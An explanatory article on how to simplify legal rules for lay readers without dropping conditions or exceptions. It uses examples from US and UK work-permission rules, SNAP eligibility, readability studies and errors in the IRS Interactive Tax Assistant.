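# Simplifying legal rules for lay users without introducing confident errors

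## What it means to explain a legal rule to a lay user

Explaining law to lay users means turning statutes, regulations and official rulings into statements that a person without legal training can act on. Governments, charities and advice agencies have long done this through leaflets, web pages and telephone lines, and AI systems now do a growing share of it for benefits, immigration and tax. Many readers have little schooling or a limited command of the language, so the explanation has to be simple. But a simplified explanation can leave out a fact that decides the reader's case, and then state the wrong result clearly and confidently.

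A temporary worker in the United States might ask, "Can I work while my visa is being renewed?" For many such workers, the answer is in one paragraph of *Classes of aliens authorized to accept employment*, in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. Workers in certain listed classes may keep working for the same employer for up to 240 days after their permitted stay runs out, if someone filed for an extension in time. The permission ends early if the government denies the extension, and any limits on the original permission still apply. The paragraph does not contain the worker's word "visa" and instead uses the terms "status" and "authorized period of stay".

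Other people who ask the question in the same words need a different answer. Many immigrants work on a permit card, the employment authorization document. Until October 2025, filing a renewal application on time automatically extended many of these cards by up to 540 days. The Department of Homeland Security rule *Removal of the Automatic Extension of Employment Authorization Documents* (2025) ended that for renewals filed on or after 30 October 2025, with exceptions for extensions that rest on other legal provisions. So a permit holder who files on time may still have to stop work on the day the card expires. Some science and engineering graduates on student status get a 180-day extension under a separate paragraph of the eCFR text. A permanent resident whose card expires needs to renew it but keeps the right to work.

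Britain also has a version of this rule, called Section 3C leave. Right to Remain, which publishes guides to the immigration system, explains it on a page updated on 30 November 2026. In one example, Marek's visa expires on 10 March. If he applies to extend it on 1 March and hears nothing by the 10th, his old conditions continue, including any right to work. If he applies on 15 March, he doesn't have this protection.

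A usable answer therefore has to give the result, the facts it depends on, the next step and any deadline. The next step is easy to forget because it is often not in the rule. *DHS Ends Automatic Extension of Employment Authorization* (2025), a bulletin from USCIS, the agency that decides these applications, advises permit holders to file up to 180 days before the card expires, since waiting makes a gap in permission more likely. In Britain, the practical problem is proving the right to work. Marek's online record may show a date that has passed, and Right to Remain advises people in that position to have the employer use the Home Office's Employer Checking Service, which aims to reply within five working days. Without that check, he could lose his job despite being entitled to work.

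### The form of a rule

Rules like these have the form "result R if A and B, unless C." In the American example, R is permission to keep working for the same employer for up to 240 days. A is belonging to a listed class, B is filing an extension request on time, and C is a denial. A *condition* is any fact the result depends on, such as age, income, status or a date. An *exception* is a condition that reverses the result, as C does.

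Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations, and only one of them (A and B true, C false) leads to R. A bare "yes" is right for that one and wrong for the other seven. "Yes, if you applied in time", which most people would take to mean "otherwise no", is right for five of the eight. "Yes, if you are in a listed class and applied in time" is right for seven. These are counts of combinations, not people. An omitted exception may affect very few readers, but it changes the answer for them.

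In the eighth combination, the government has refused the worker's extension. The refusal may come months after the user asks the question, when follow-up questions could not have settled it, so the answer has to include the exception, "if they say no, you must stop."

Even a condition in plain English, such as "filed in time", can contain other conditions. *Employment Authorization with Pending Extension Petition*, a guidance page of the US National Institutes of Health, requires that USCIS receive the petition, with the proper fees, before the worker's current status expires. If an employer posts the petition on the last day and it arrives the next morning, it is late. According to the page, the petition need only be pending, which matters to a worker who believes that nobody may work without an approval.

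A person who fails the test for one rule may still pass under another, as the graduates with their 180 days do, because "if" does not mean "only if". An explanation can therefore be too strict if it omits an alternative route, as well as too generous if it omits a condition. For example, a visa applicant in the UK who cannot afford the fee can keep Section 3C protection by requesting a fee waiver before the visa expires and then making a valid application within ten working days of the decision on the waiver. Right to Remain adds that since 8 October 2026 the application must be of the type for which the person sought the waiver. Someone who is told only "you must apply and pay before your visa expires" may give up a right they still had.

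### Plainness, precision and hedging

People who complain that an official answer is "too complicated" or "too vague" may mean any of three things. *Plainness* is how easy the words are. *Precision* is how many of the conditions the answer states. *Hedging* is how much doubt it expresses. The sample answers below are for a worker on an H-1B visa, which is for specialist professionals and is on the American list. Each of the last three differs from the first in one respect.

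| Sample answer | Plainness | Precision | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can keep working while you wait." | High | Low | None |
| "Employment authorization continues during the pendency of the extension application." | Low | Low | None |
| "Yes, you can keep working for the same employer for up to 240 days after your stay runs out, if the government got your employer's request and the fee before that day. If the government says no, you must stop." | High | High | None |
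| "You can probably keep working while you wait, but I am not sure." | High | Low | Strong |

The second answer sounds legal but contains no more law than the first. The third uses only everyday words, which is some evidence that precision does not require legal language. Precision does require length, though. The third answer takes forty words rather than eight and still omits that earlier limits on the job continue to apply. The fourth discloses its weakness but does not help the worker fix it, because the worker cannot tell which fact to check.

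Simpler wording can also change a rule's conditions without anyone noticing. For example, "if your visa ties you to one employer" describes nearly everyone on the 240-day list, but it can't safely replace the list of classes. Under the eCFR text, international cultural exchange visitors are also tied to a single employer, yet they are not on the list, so the simpler wording would mislead them into thinking the rule covers them.

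Specialists define *plain language* as wording, structure and layout that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need. *Easy language* goes further to serve people with cognitive or reading disabilities. A good *readability score*, a number computed from features such as sentence and word length, is not the same as either. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI tool that rewrites text for a chosen audience, and evaluates it on Wikipedia sentences using readability formulas and measures of overlap with reference texts. With one of the two models used, the versions for scientists scored at a US school grade of 6.3 and those for the general public at 6.2. The similar scores could mean either that the tool hardly adapted the text or that the formula did not detect the adaptation.

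Their own showcase example is more telling. The original, a research abstract about software that sorts pictures, reports "top-1 and top-5 error rates" of 37.5% and 17.0%. These rates are how often the right label was missing from the program's first guess and from its first five. In the simplified version, the program makes a mistake "only 37.5% of the top time", a phrase that is meaningless even though every word in it is easy. To catch such errors, somebody has to test comprehension, which is what readers can correctly answer or do after reading.

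### Wrong, incomplete and doubtful answers

An answer is *wrong* if one of its statements is false. For example, "You must stop work until the extension is approved" is wrong for an H-1B worker whose employer filed in time. An answer is *incomplete* if its statements are true for some people but it leaves out something this reader needs. A rough test is whether fixing the answer requires removing a sentence or only adding one. An *omission* is whatever an incomplete answer lacks, whether a condition, an exception, a deadline or an option.

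A simplified rule that is correct for one person can mislead another. *Employing staff waiting for visa extensions*, a British guide for employers, states that Section 3C leave is automatic when a person applies to extend before the current permission expires. On its own, that statement is right for Marek but would mislead Lina, another of Right to Remain's examples, who applies on 1 March and is refused on 5 March, five days before her visa expires. Her protection may never have started. A correct statement can also become outdated. "Renewing your permit on time extends it by up to 540 days" was correct for many permit holders in September 2025, but it became false for new applicants at the end of October because the extension now depended on the filing date.

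A *confident error* is a false statement or an omission in an answer, with no warning that the answer may not apply to the reader. It makes little difference to the reader which of the two it is. The harm comes through *reliance*, which means acting on the answer without checking it elsewhere.

One remedy for confident errors is to signal doubt, with either a hedge or a disclaimer. A *hedge* applies to a particular statement, as in "I am not sure the 240-day limit applies to your type of visa." A *disclaimer* is a general warning that accompanies every answer, such as the notice in *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) that "AI tools can sometimes make mistakes." Because a disclaimer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, it cannot help users tell the two apart, though it may make them warier in general. A hedge can help if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. That depends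 on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct.

A *conditional answer* states the result for each group and leaves readers to work out which group they are in, as in "Yes if you applied before 10 March, otherwise no." The "if" does not express any doubt. A system can also ask for the missing fact, or it can decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*.

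*Formal law* consists of binding statutes, regulations and rulings. *Informal guidance* consists of the leaflets, web pages and tools that explain them, and it is nearly all that lay users ever see. Such guidance is prone to *simplexity*, the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky's term for presenting complex law as simple without simplifying the law or pointing out its complexity.

### The readers

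A conditional answer works only if readers can tell which group they belong to. The best evidence on how many can comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022–23. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 26% of adults on average scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. At Level 1, people can handle a short text on one page when the question matches the wording fairly directly and takes a single step. At Level 2, where another 31% scored, people can weigh more than one criterion at once. Level 4 is the first level described as frequently involving "conditional information", and only about 12% of adults reach Level 4 or 5.

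Level 4 tasks also involve long, dense documents full of distracting material, and the survey did not isolate the effect of one conditional clause in a short answer, so we can't conclude that 88% of adults cannot follow an "unless". Still, a page of legal guidance with its conditions scattered across several paragraphs looks much more like a Level 4 task than a Level 1 task.

Legal rules are difficult partly because deadlines and income limits require some arithmetic. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), reports that 31% of adults scored low in either literacy or numeracy. The figure is 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. The official release, the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), reports that literacy among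 the weakest tenth has been falling in most countries. The survey excludes people over 65, many of whom need to understand pension and care rules.

Limited command of the official language is a separate problem. In the United States, 74.2 million people aged five and over spoke a language other than English at home in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, and 63.1% of them said they spoke English "very well". The remaining 27.4 million or so, about one in twelve people in that age group, count as having limited English proficiency in American statistics. This category includes people who rate their English as "well", according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*.

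The Learning and Work Institute's *Response to Census 2021 data on English language proficiency* reports that 1.04 million adults in England and Wales cannot speak English well or at all. The British cut-off is stricter, so the two totals are not comparable. Both rely on people's own judgement of how well they speak English, which is an imperfect guide to how well they can read an official letter.

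Limited schooling should not be confused with limited knowledge of the local language, though it often is. When adults could not take part in an OECD survey because of language, surveyors gave them a short doorstep questionnaire available in 43 languages. Of these people, 91% were immigrants and 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. An engineer who has just arrived may need only a translation.

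### The systems

Lay users in late 2026 encounter four broad kinds of system. The oldest is the question-and-answer tree. A lawyer or official writes every question and result in advance, with roughly one question per condition, and the user clicks through to a result. The tree will not omit a condition that its designers included, but it cannot handle situations they did not foresee, and somebody has to rebuild it when the law changes.

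Chatbots that answer from official pages take questions in the user's own words. They rely on *retrieval*, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, for example, covers some 80,000 pages and "does not attempt to provide advice", according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the launch notice from Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS). *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026) describes a study based on interviews with officials at 22 American state agencies. Such agencies use chatbots of various designs, mostly for routine questions. Some learned from chat records that the public's words differ from the official ones, as with "visa" and "status". Reserving chatbots for routine questions is difficult because a question such as "Can I work while my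 visa is being renewed?" can sound routine when it isn't.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not limited to a fixed set of official pages, although they can search the web. They probably reach far more people with legal questions than any government tool. GDS cites figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. Three-quarters of online adults at least sometimes read the AI summaries above search results, so a person can receive an AI explanation of a visa rule without choosing to ask an AI.

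The last kind serves advisers, such as staff at a charity, library or benefits office, who put the question to the system and pass on the answer. An adviser can notice that the date of the application is missing and ask for it. Experiments are needed to test whether advisers do catch such gaps when a fluent answer is already on the screen.

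## Why legal text is hard to read and what plain rewriting gains

Officials, advisers and chatbots that explain rules start from text that most people find hard. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, in a collection of about ten million words, to find out which features make legal text difficult. Contracts had far more passive verbs, rare words, non-standard capital letters and clauses that interrupt a sentence.

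They then ran two experiments with 184 people. Readers understood and remembered less of a contract excerpt when it had these features than when it expressed the same content without them. Interrupting clauses harmed recall the most. MIT News' *Objection* reports that readers also did better with common words such as "tenant" and "landlord" than with rare ones such as "lessee" and "lessor", and that passives and capitals made no difference. However, *Tackling Legalese* (2014), which deals with the instructions judges give to juries, links passives to poorer comprehension.

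Plain rewriting improved recall moderately. Non-lawyers recalled about 38% of the legal version and between 45% and 50% of the plain one, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. These scores measure memory, whereas someone with a benefits letter can reread it.

### Clauses in the middle of sentences

Linguists call an interrupting clause *center-embedded*. The researchers give the example of a contract sentence about severance pay, in which a 22-word definition in brackets separates a payment by the company from the tax that might apply to it. Their rewrite makes the statement about tax without interruption and puts the definition in separate sentences.

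The usual explanation for the difficulty is working memory. Readers must remember the subject of a sentence until they reach the verb, while making sense of everything in between. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) calls the burden of keeping incomplete material in memory a *storage cost*. It cites experiments in English and Japanese in which people read more slowly as the embedding got deeper, particularly when they entered a new embedded clause. A clause at the end of a sentence is easier because the reader has already finished the main statement.

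With two levels of embedding, people can lose part of a sentence. In an experiment for *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, participants completed sentences that began "The report that the doctor who the diplomat". A grammatical ending needs three verbs, as in "mistrusted cured the patient was surprising". The ending "mistrusted was surprising" has only two, which leaves "the doctor" without a verb. In a legal sentence, the lost part could be a condition, and the reader may not notice.

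### One benefits rule, rewritten

SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, has a fast track for very poor households. A drafter could fit the main tests into one sentence:

> A household may be eligible to receive SNAP benefits within seven days of applying if it has less than $100 in liquid resources and less than $150 in gross monthly income, or if its gross monthly income and liquid resources together are less than its monthly rent or mortgage plus utility costs.

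Thirty-six words separate "household" from its verb, "may". A rewrite can start by changing only the order, so that the result comes first: "A household may be eligible to receive SNAP benefits within seven days of applying if…"

The next step is to put the two tests on separate lines under the words "if either of these is true". This keeps the meaning of the "or" clear, which is easy to miss in the long sentence because there is an "and" on each side of it.

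Vocabulary comes last and needs the most care. "Gross income" can become "income before tax and other deductions" but not just "income", because many people would then count their take-home pay. Someone who earns $160 before deductions and takes home $140 would wrongly conclude that they pass the $150 test. "Liquid resources" can become "cash or money it can get quickly". "Savings" would be shorter, but a reader might leave out the cash in a drawer. The result is:

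> You may be able to get SNAP food benefits within 7 days of applying if either of these is true:
>
> - Your household has less than $100 in cash or money it can get quickly, and less than $150 a month in income before tax and other deductions.
> - Your household pays more each month for rent or mortgage and utilities than the total of its cash, money it can get quickly, and monthly income before deductions.
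>
> Other households may qualify too.

The last line is there because the official wording introduces the two tests with "for example". The new version has 82 words instead of 50, and it keeps both tests and all the amounts.

The official wording above is quoted in Governing's *Say What?*, Matt Watkins's opinion column on bad government prose. In the column's plain version, people who "have almost nothing and cannot cover" their rent can get food help this week. This is much easier to read than the 82-word original, but it changes the rule by replacing "or" with "and" and dropping the dollar amounts. A family with $600 in the bank, $900 a month in income and $1,600 a month in rent and utility bills passes the second test by $100, but may not think it has almost nothing. A man with $50 and no income who stays with his sister for free passes the first test, but he has no rent to cover. Either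 might read the column's version and not apply.

The two rewrites show the difference between simplifying form and simplifying content. Simplifying *form* changes the words, their order and the layout but keeps every condition and result, so it need not lose any precision. Simplifying *content* removes or merges conditions, which always makes the rule less precise.

The line between safe and risky simplification is hardest to draw in vocabulary. *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a commentary on the 2022 study, warns that some legal terms have specific meanings, so replacing them with common words could introduce risk. But it also cites a count in which courts had interpreted only 3% of the words in a standard property contract. This suggests that most of a legal text can be reworded, and that a careful editor can concentrate on the few terms that can't.

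### The objection from contract drafters

Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contracts, criticizes the 2022 study in Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*. He argues that drafters have long known what contract prose looks like, and that counting its features across a corpus doesn't help anyone fix a particular clause. He calls the rewritten severance sentence "still a mess". He also thinks it would be preposterous to give up definitions in the middle of sentences, which he finds useful.

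This objection is largely fair as a criticism of the word counts. *Readable Contracts, part 2* adds that the contracts were commercial ones between companies with lawyers, and that its author saw no leases or credit-card agreements among them. But the objection doesn't address the reader experiments, because a drafter can know every feature of contract prose and still not know which one most impairs a reader's recall.

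*So much for plain language*, a related study by the same team (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson), analysed about 225 million words and found that US federal laws remain full of difficult structures despite decades of campaigns for plain language. One of these structures is the center-embedded clause, which interrupts another clause, but the study's software counted any dependent clause that had a word after it in the sentence. By that test, "If you applied in time, you can keep working" has a center-embedded clause, although the "if" clause doesn't interrupt anything. Legal rules often open with "if", so the study probably overstates how much of the law is hard to read because of center-embedding.

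The same study counted words that had a more common synonym. The software treated each word as having its rarest meaning, looked up synonyms in a dictionary database, and checked how often they occurred in film subtitles. This method finds candidates for simplification, but it does not show whether a court would treat a word and its synonym alike.

### Why people write this way

One theory of why lawyers avoid plain wording, the "curse of knowledge", is that they are so used to legal language that they no longer notice its difficulty. In 2023, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested this by giving the same kind of reading task to 105 American lawyers (*Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, Scientific American). The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal versions and just over 50% of the plain ones. Legal language was therefore harder for lawyers too, and lay readers given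 the plain version did about as well as lawyers given the original. A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written and equally enforceable, and said they would be more likely to hire the person who wrote them.

In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Adams reasonably questions whether the experiment's extracts were typical. One "legalese" extract used "inter se" (between themselves), which he found in just 21 contracts filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". If the other extracts were as unusual, simplifying an ordinary document would help less than the experiment suggests. He also suspects that the extracts left out the phrases lawyers argue over, which would make it easy to rate the plain versions as equally enforceable.

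In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) next asked 200 American adults without legal training to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and also stories about people who commit them. Center-embedded clauses appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories. The researchers thought that lawyers might produce embedding by squeezing new conditions into old sentences, so for some of the texts they gave participants extra details after the first draft. This made no significant difference.

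Stories need fewer conditions than laws, so a second experiment compared laws with descriptions of laws. Eighty people wrote either a law or, in the role of a tour guide, a description of the law for foreign visitors. Embedded clauses appeared in 54.6% of the sentences in the laws and about half as often in the descriptions, though still in 25.7% of sentences.

The researchers believe that convoluted sentences signal authority, much as rhyme marks a magic spell. In Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, Adams thinks it more likely that the participants copied what they thought law looks like. The researchers' results fit both explanations. In a later experiment, *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law*, people rated the authority of legal provisions. The ratings only partly support the spell theory. Provisions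 with jargon were rated higher, but only when the sentences were simple and the word "shall" was absent.

Language models can also produce prose that is hard to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared recent models' writing with human writing in chat, coding and school essays. All nine of the leading or near-leading models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and most put more distance between words that belong together. Many of these features became less common when the researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which suggests that the content did not require them. The models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons. The evidence is indirect because none of the texts explained law, but asking a chatbot for a "simple" answer may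 not be enough to get simple sentences.

### Jury instructions and contracts

Researchers were studying how to rewrite legal language long before these studies, often with juries. California once told its jurors, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Randall (2019) uses these lines to show the difficulties jurors face, especially those with less education or a different first language. Since 2003 the instruction has been "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The old version is hard to read because it uses abstract nouns, a rare word and a double negative, though it has no center-embedded clauses. The rewrite drops "innocent" without losing meaning because "make mistakes" already implies that the person isn't lying.

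In 1979 Charrow and Charrow asked people to put California's standard civil jury instructions into their own words, and they paraphrased only about half of the content correctly. Comprehension improved when the researchers simplified the language. The Jury Expert summarises their finding as showing that the language was a greater obstacle than the legal ideas. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* gives a typical range of 50% to 70% for mock jurors' comprehension scores, and attributes some of the spread to whether the test asked them to paraphrase or choose from a list.

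A rewrite that jurors understand is of little use if it gets the law wrong. Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984), in *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, addressed this by having judges rate their new instructions, which covered matters such as reasonable doubt and criminal intent. The judges approved. Studies that measure only whether a text is easier to understand lack this expert check.

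Readers can misunderstand rare words without noticing, which is worse than being confused by them. *Just language* (2018) describes former jurors who thought that "a preponderance of the evidence" meant a slow, careful pondering of it. The phrase means that a claim is more likely true than not. These jurors had no reason to ask for help because they thought they understood it.

Contracts show the limits of rewording more clearly. Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, tested three kinds of simplification on readers without legal knowledge. Simpler words and sentences helped, but comprehension stayed low, partly because the legal concepts themselves were difficult and sometimes contradicted what readers already believed about the law. A tenant who is sure that no landlord may ever keep a deposit can read a plain clause on deposits and still misunderstand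 it.

### Letters about tax and food aid

*Indirect effects of simplified tax communications on compliance* (Celik Katreniak, Cingl and Lorko, 2025) reports the laboratory experiment that comes closest to testing an official explanation. In it, 616 students in Bratislava and Prague each received one of four letters about the Slovak tax on selling property. The letters gave the same information in different forms. The students first judged whether they owed tax in an imagined sale and decided whether to declare it. They then judged the cases of six other people, half of whom owed the tax, and could earn money for correct answers.

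| Letter | Readability score (higher is easier) | Correct on the six cases | Declared the tax | Seconds on first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the tax act | 18.2 | 82% | 58% | 331 |
| Tax authority's website | 57.4 | 84% | 59% | 298 |
| Simplified letter | 71.6 | 90% | 61% | 274 |
| Simplified letter in table layout | 71.6 | 90% | 53% | 239 |

The eight-point gain cut wrong answers by nearly half, from 18% to about 10%. The readability score was a poor guide to this gain, since most of the score's improvement came between the tax act and the website, where the gain in correct answers was too small to be statistically reliable. The table layout saved time on the first task but did not make the answers more accurate.

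The differences in declaring the tax were not significant. This doesn't mean the letters failed, because the game rewarded evasion. A student who evaded the tax would get 14,000 tokens on average, against 12,500 for one who paid. The researchers also report that simpler letters worked indirectly, by making students expect to feel guiltier about evasion. This evidence is weaker than the results on understanding, since the effect on guilt is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

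The reported effects are much larger outside the laboratory. According to the Governing column, Washington state rewrote one tax letter in 2003 and compliance tripled, bringing in $800,000 in new revenue. The column also cites a randomised study in Pennsylvania in which simplified mailings about SNAP nearly doubled enrolment, and mailings plus help with the application tripled it.

Neither figure isolates the effect of plain wording. The column mentions no control group for Washington and does not say what the comparison group in Pennsylvania received. If those people got no letter, the doubling shows the value of telling people that they may qualify, and a badly written letter might have achieved much of it. The further gain came from personal help with the forms. Enrolment and payment also don't measure understanding. A person can apply for food aid without knowing the income limit, and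 the agency will then check it for them, but someone who wrongly decides not to apply gets no such check.

### How much of the difficulty is in the wording

No experiment fully separates the difficulty of law's wording from the difficulty of its content, but the Slovak letters allow a rough estimate for one rule and one group of readers. With the conditions held constant, better wording removed a little under half of the errors. The rest could come from the rule itself, from carelessness or from wording that was still too hard. In the contract experiments, plain versions raised recall by 7 to 12 percentage points, but readers still didn't recall at least half of the content, partly because of ordinary forgetting. Both results are consistent with Masson and Waldron's finding that rewording helps but leaves a good deal of misunderstanding.

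The readers in these experiments were also mostly unlike the people who most need simpler legal text. The Slovak letters went to university students, who had completed about two years of study on average. The lay writers were native English speakers recruited online, and people who sign up for written tasks there can presumably read fairly well. Little of this evidence comes from adults with low literacy or people reading in a second language.

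It is still unclear whether weaker readers gain more from plain wording. In *What did I sign?*, Martínez, Mollica and colleagues (2021) found that people with less language experience understood less of a contract, but that plain wording helped everyone by a similar amount. *Improving jury instructions* (2017) reports that online workers did worse than undergraduates and improved more when the instructions were in plain English. In that study, both groups also understood more when they could read along instead of only listening.

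Weak readers have more to gain from simpler sentences, but they may still be unable to apply a rule, however simply it is written. The rewritten SNAP rule uses short clauses and everyday words, but the reader still has to add up cash, other available money and a month's income, then compare the total with the cost of housing and utilities.

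## How official plain-language guidance departs from the law

A careful rewrite, like the longer version of the SNAP rule, keeps every condition. Official guidance often leaves some out, and readers have no way to tell. This practice is called simplexity. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017) contrasts it with simplicity, which requires a change in the law itself. A leaflet that omits an exception is an example of simplexity while the exception is in force, but it would be simple and correct if Congress abolished the exception.

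The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires American agencies to explain the law in language the public can understand, but it leaves the statutes as they are. Blank and Osofsky (2022), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, find this ironic, because the Act gives people without advisers a second version of the law that lacks some of the protections of the first. They quote a former drafter of federal tax legislation who didn't think it mattered much how the tax code looked to a lay person.

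### Three departures in tax publications

Guidance can depart from the law by stating contested law as settled, leaving out exceptions and requirements, or presenting the agency's own positions as law. Publication 502, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guide to medical expenses, is an example of the first. It lets taxpayers deduct the cost of travelling to a different city if their main reason for going is "receiving medical services" and they need to make the journey to get them. It excludes trips for general health or a change of environment, "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor".

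The tax scholar Emily Cauble explains in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (2026) that the courts have sometimes been more generous than Publication 502. In 1949 the Tax Court refused a deduction for trips to the seashore and Arizona that a cardiologist had recommended to a heart patient. But in 1954 it allowed a deduction for the Watkinses, a married couple whose doctors had prescribed the Florida sun, although Mrs Watkins saw no doctor while she was there. A reader in her position would probably conclude from Publication 502 that she could not claim the deduction.

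Publication 525, on taxable income, departs from the law in both of the other ways in a few lines about prizes. It tells winners to count a prize as income unless they "refuse to accept" it. The rule on refusals comes from a 1957 IRS ruling about someone who turned down a free holiday, but the publication does not distinguish it from what Congress enacted. The publication also omits a limit from a 1958 ruling, which held that a game-show contestant who had his winnings paid straight to a tax-exempt organisation still had to count them as his income. In Cauble's example, Mindy wins a refrigerator in a raffle and asks the organisers to send it to a friend. She may well think she has refused it, but its value is part of her income.

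More is at stake than the tax on a refrigerator when an agency turns its publications into a tool that seems to answer a person's own question.

### The Interactive Tax Assistant

In 2008 the IRS built a question-and-answer system for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from printed publications. The agency opened a public version, the Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA), in 2010. Blank and Osofsky report in *Automated Agencies* that the ITA covered 55 topics by January 2021 and had more than five million visits in 2020, about twice the usual number. The user picks a topic, answers a series of questions from fixed lists of options, and gets a result. Zelenak points out in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* that the ITA is only an automated decision tree, and that paper decision trees go back to 1963.

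ITA often handles simple matters, such as filing deadlines, accurately. In Blank and Osofsky's example of a misleading "yes", a car salesman who wants to become a manager at his dealership uses ITA to find out whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA. One question is whether he needs the degree to meet the "minimum educational requirements" of his trade or his employer's. He answers no, because the dealership has no such rule. After a few more questions, he gets the answer that the expenses are deductible. Courts refused such deductions in 1983 and 1988 but allowed them in 1977 and 2005. ITA's questions don't cover his reasons for taking the degree, and its answer doesn't indicate that courts have disagreed.

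Blank and Osofsky changed the example for their 2025 book, also called *Automated Agencies*. Cauble (2025) examines the new version in *Exceptional Cases*. A recent graduate has just started work at a large company and may not be able to afford an MBA without the deduction. One of ITA's questions is whether the expenses relate to a trade, business or employment "already established" when the studies began. The graduate answers yes because they already have the job, and the result is again that the expenses are deductible. Further down, the same answer includes the statement that under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, the 2017 tax reform, "employee educational expenses are no longer deductible".

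For this user, the added sentence overrides everything above it. It would also override the salesman's answer for any year the Act covers, since he is an employee too. His main problem in those years is that Congress has removed the deduction, not that the courts disagree. The answer includes the decisive condition, but only after a "yes" that many users will take as final.

The questions in a decision tree are another source of error. Cauble notes that "already established" sounds like everyday English but has a legal meaning that a lay user is unlikely to know. A tree can therefore contain the right condition and still give the wrong result, because the user has to apply the law to answer the question.

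This can also produce a wrong answer against the taxpayer. Suppose the parents of a student with a swimming scholarship use ITA to check whether it is taxable. One question is how much of it was payment for services that she was "required to perform as a condition" of receiving it. The university's letter requires her to stay eligible for swim meets and mentions fundraising events, so the parents choose "All" and get the result that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university will not cancel it when the student can't take part, for instance because of an injury. ITA has no question about this in the example. The example is less clear-cut than the MBA one, because the letter also makes the scholarship depend on physical fitness. Blank and Osofsky claim only that the family "could have had legal grounds" for leaving the scholarship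 out of her income.

### Who gets a wrong "yes" and who a wrong "no"

Wallace's *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”* describes a clearer example of a wrong "no", from the 2025 book. A chronically ill taxpayer pays an aide to look after her at home and asks ITA whether she can deduct the cost. The answer is that household help is not a deductible medical expense. That is right for someone who employs a cleaner, but the statute allows a deduction for some care of the chronically ill.

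According to Relias Media's *Who would have thought the IRS was on our side?*, a Clinton-era trade-press report, the main condition for deducting the cost of care is that the patient must need help with at least two activities of daily living, or supervision because of Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment. NDPAP, which runs a directory of home-care agencies, adds that a doctor must certify the illness and that the care must follow a prescribed plan. The taxpayer must also itemise deductions, and only medical expenses above 7.5% of adjusted gross income count.

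The entry page for this part of ITA, the IRS's *Can I deduct my medical and dental expenses?*, lists what users should have ready: their filing status, their income, the year, the type and amount of the expenses, and any reimbursement. The list includes nothing about the patient's health.

For a patient who itemises and has expenses above the threshold, the table compares the law with ITA's short answer and with an invented short answer that mentions the illness but omits the care plan.

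| Certified as chronically ill? | Care follows a prescribed plan? | Deductible by law? | "Household help is not deductible" | "Home care is deductible if you are chronically ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Wrong "no"** | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | **Wrong "yes"** |
| No | Yes | No | Right | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Right |

Each short answer is right in three of the four rows, but they are wrong for different people. ITA's answer is wrong for the patient for whom Congress wrote the exception. The invented answer is wrong for a patient who has hired an aide without a plan, and who might have asked her doctor for a plan if she had known she needed one. In general, leaving out a requirement produces a wrong "yes", while leaving out an exception that lets more people qualify produces a wrong "no".

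A wrong "no" is much less likely to be discovered. If the patient without a plan claims the deduction, the IRS may audit her return and reject the claim, but if the patient with a plan claims nothing, an auditor has nothing to question. Blank and Osofsky point out that the government typically has no reason to challenge people who ask for too little, so nobody tells them what they have lost. The patient is also unlikely to complain, because the answer was clear and she believed it.

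Most wrong "yes" answers probably go unnoticed too, because the IRS audits few returns. According to Cauble, it audited 1% of returns for 2017 that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3% of the rest. But someone who gets a wrong "no" will discover it only by learning the rule elsewhere, perhaps after the deadline for correcting a return.

### Emma, the immigration assistant

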